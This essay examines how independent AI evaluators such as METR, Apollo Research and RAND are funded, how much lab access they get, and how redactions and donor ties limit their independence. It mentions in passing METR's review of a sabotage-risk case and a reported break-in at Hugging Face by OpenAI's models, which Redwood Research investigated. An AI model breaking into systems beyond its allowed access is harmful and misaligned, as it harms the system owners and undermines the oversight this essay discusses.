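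In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but thinks the program falls well short of Altman's promise. That seems right, since an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues would have trouble getting much done.

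### How candid can an embedded evaluator be?

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of the claim that new organizations are more candid. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at the company and studied internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

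In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. METR calculated from the private version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

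METR has disagreed with its hosts before. When it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, it accepted the conclusion but found several of the supporting arguments weak (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that METR will publish criticism, but in both cases it agreed that the risk was low. Its willingness to criticize would face a harder test if it thought a model was too dangerous to run and Anthropic disagreed.

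The same work shows that evaluators with deep access may be unable to publish much of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely but reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anyone who fears a race should take that reason seriously, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their best internal models for a pilot assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says otherwise.

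When the evidence is secret, readers have to trust the evaluator. An established name would be most useful here, but a few years ago most members of Congress had probably never heard of the organization doing the work.

Security is another problem for a small organization that knows several companies' secrets. In March 2026, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, others tried and failed to reach internal data (METR, 2026). The security team required by RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) would be about two-thirds the size of METR's entire staff. Working on a company's premises and equipment reduces this problem because fewer secrets have to leave the company.

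### Donors, customers and free tokens

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few people, and has no powers that Anthropic couldn't take away. The last point is the strongest. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't remove them. FFRDC staff are not much better protected, since the Pentagon's test office was able to cancel all of IDA's tasks, but a federal regulation does at least govern their purpose.

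The complaint about staff numbers is weaker. Anthropic employs thousands of people, but METR does not have to watch all of them to check a particular claim. Fewer than three full-time staff produced the estimate of Anthropic's speed.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would usually have to step aside. METR takes no payment from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* rules out donations from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. Losing them would hamper METR's research but probably wouldn't close the organization, since tokens can't pay salaries.

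Apollo has chosen almost the opposite arrangement. It says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (Apollo Research, 2025) that it generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses payment that depends on the result and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, and would sell tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026). Income from customers makes Apollo less dependent on donors. But an evaluator has a reason to be lenient with a developer if it wants more work from them, and to make agents sound dangerous if it sells monitoring software.

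Other new organizations rely heavily on one funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026 alone. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such money depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. If so, some donors will have more to give when investors are optimistic about AI, and an evaluator's most alarming findings could reduce the value of the shares that fund its work. There is no evidence that this has changed a finding, but a funder that wants independent evaluators should worry about it.

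The evaluators are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member, was a founding adviser at Transluce. OpenAI chose both organizations. If they agree about its models, that is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between organizations with no such ties.

Governments could fund the evaluators instead. METR already has support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Public money would make evaluators less dependent on donors, but it would also expose them to sudden cuts like the one that hurt IDA.

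### Joint projects and borrowed names

A donor can also pay an old organization and a new one to work together. The largest example is Canary, a $38 million project shared by RAND and METR. RAND contributes experience in policy research, and METR contributes skill in testing what models can do on their own. The project could transform METR but make little difference to RAND's finances. METR's share of about $17 million is twice its 2025 budget. The remainder would be less than 4 percent of RAND's annual revenue, even if RAND received all of it.

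In security standards, a new organization built on RAND's work. The SL5 Task Force turned the top level of RAND's security scale into a draft standard within about a year of its founding. It could concentrate on this one job and bring in engineers from the companies that would have to implement the standard, and those companies already knew RAND's scale. RAND would probably have taken longer to write the standard, but the task force would have had a much harder time without RAND's scale to start from.

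People who move between organizations spread knowledge even without a joint project. Open Philanthropy paid for training programs at RAND and for Horizon's fellowships in Congress, partly so that people who understood AI would work near officials. New groups also turn technical safety concerns into policy themselves, which is how Apollo Research's governance team describes its job in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026). An organization that has both evaluators and people who write for officials may not need RAND for every subject.

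Funding is harder to trace when it passes through intermediaries. Gyges claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that Coefficient Giving had funded, but admits having no proof that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR. METR's public list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving. It does include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also passed Jaan Tallinn's gift on to RAND. RAND and a new evaluator may already depend on some of the same people, so splitting a grant between them may spread the risk less than a donor expects.

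### What grantmakers have said about results

Funders have explained their choices mostly by citing the people involved. When Open Philanthropy announced a $2.5 million gift to RAND, it praised Jason Matheny's earlier work and called RAND "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact". Neither that announcement nor Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* explains why the money would do more good at RAND than at a new organization, or reports what the money achieved.

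The Audacious Project's plan for RAND and METR, Canary, has a target that outsiders can check. By 2027, it aims to make it possible for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release. That is still a long way off if the OpenAI agreements are typical, since METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run.

Without published results, a funder has to choose based on the type of work. RAND is the better choice for a study that needs cleared staff or an audience at the Pentagon, provided RAND wouldn't pay for it anyway from other gifts. METR and Apollo are the better choice for testing models, because they have the specialists and AI companies have given them access.

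The source of a grant may matter as much as its recipient. Another million dollars from Coefficient Giving would pay for more research at RAND or Epoch, but it would also strengthen the complaint that one donor funds most of the field. The same amount from a donor with no stake in AI companies would pay for the same researchers and make their findings easier to believe.
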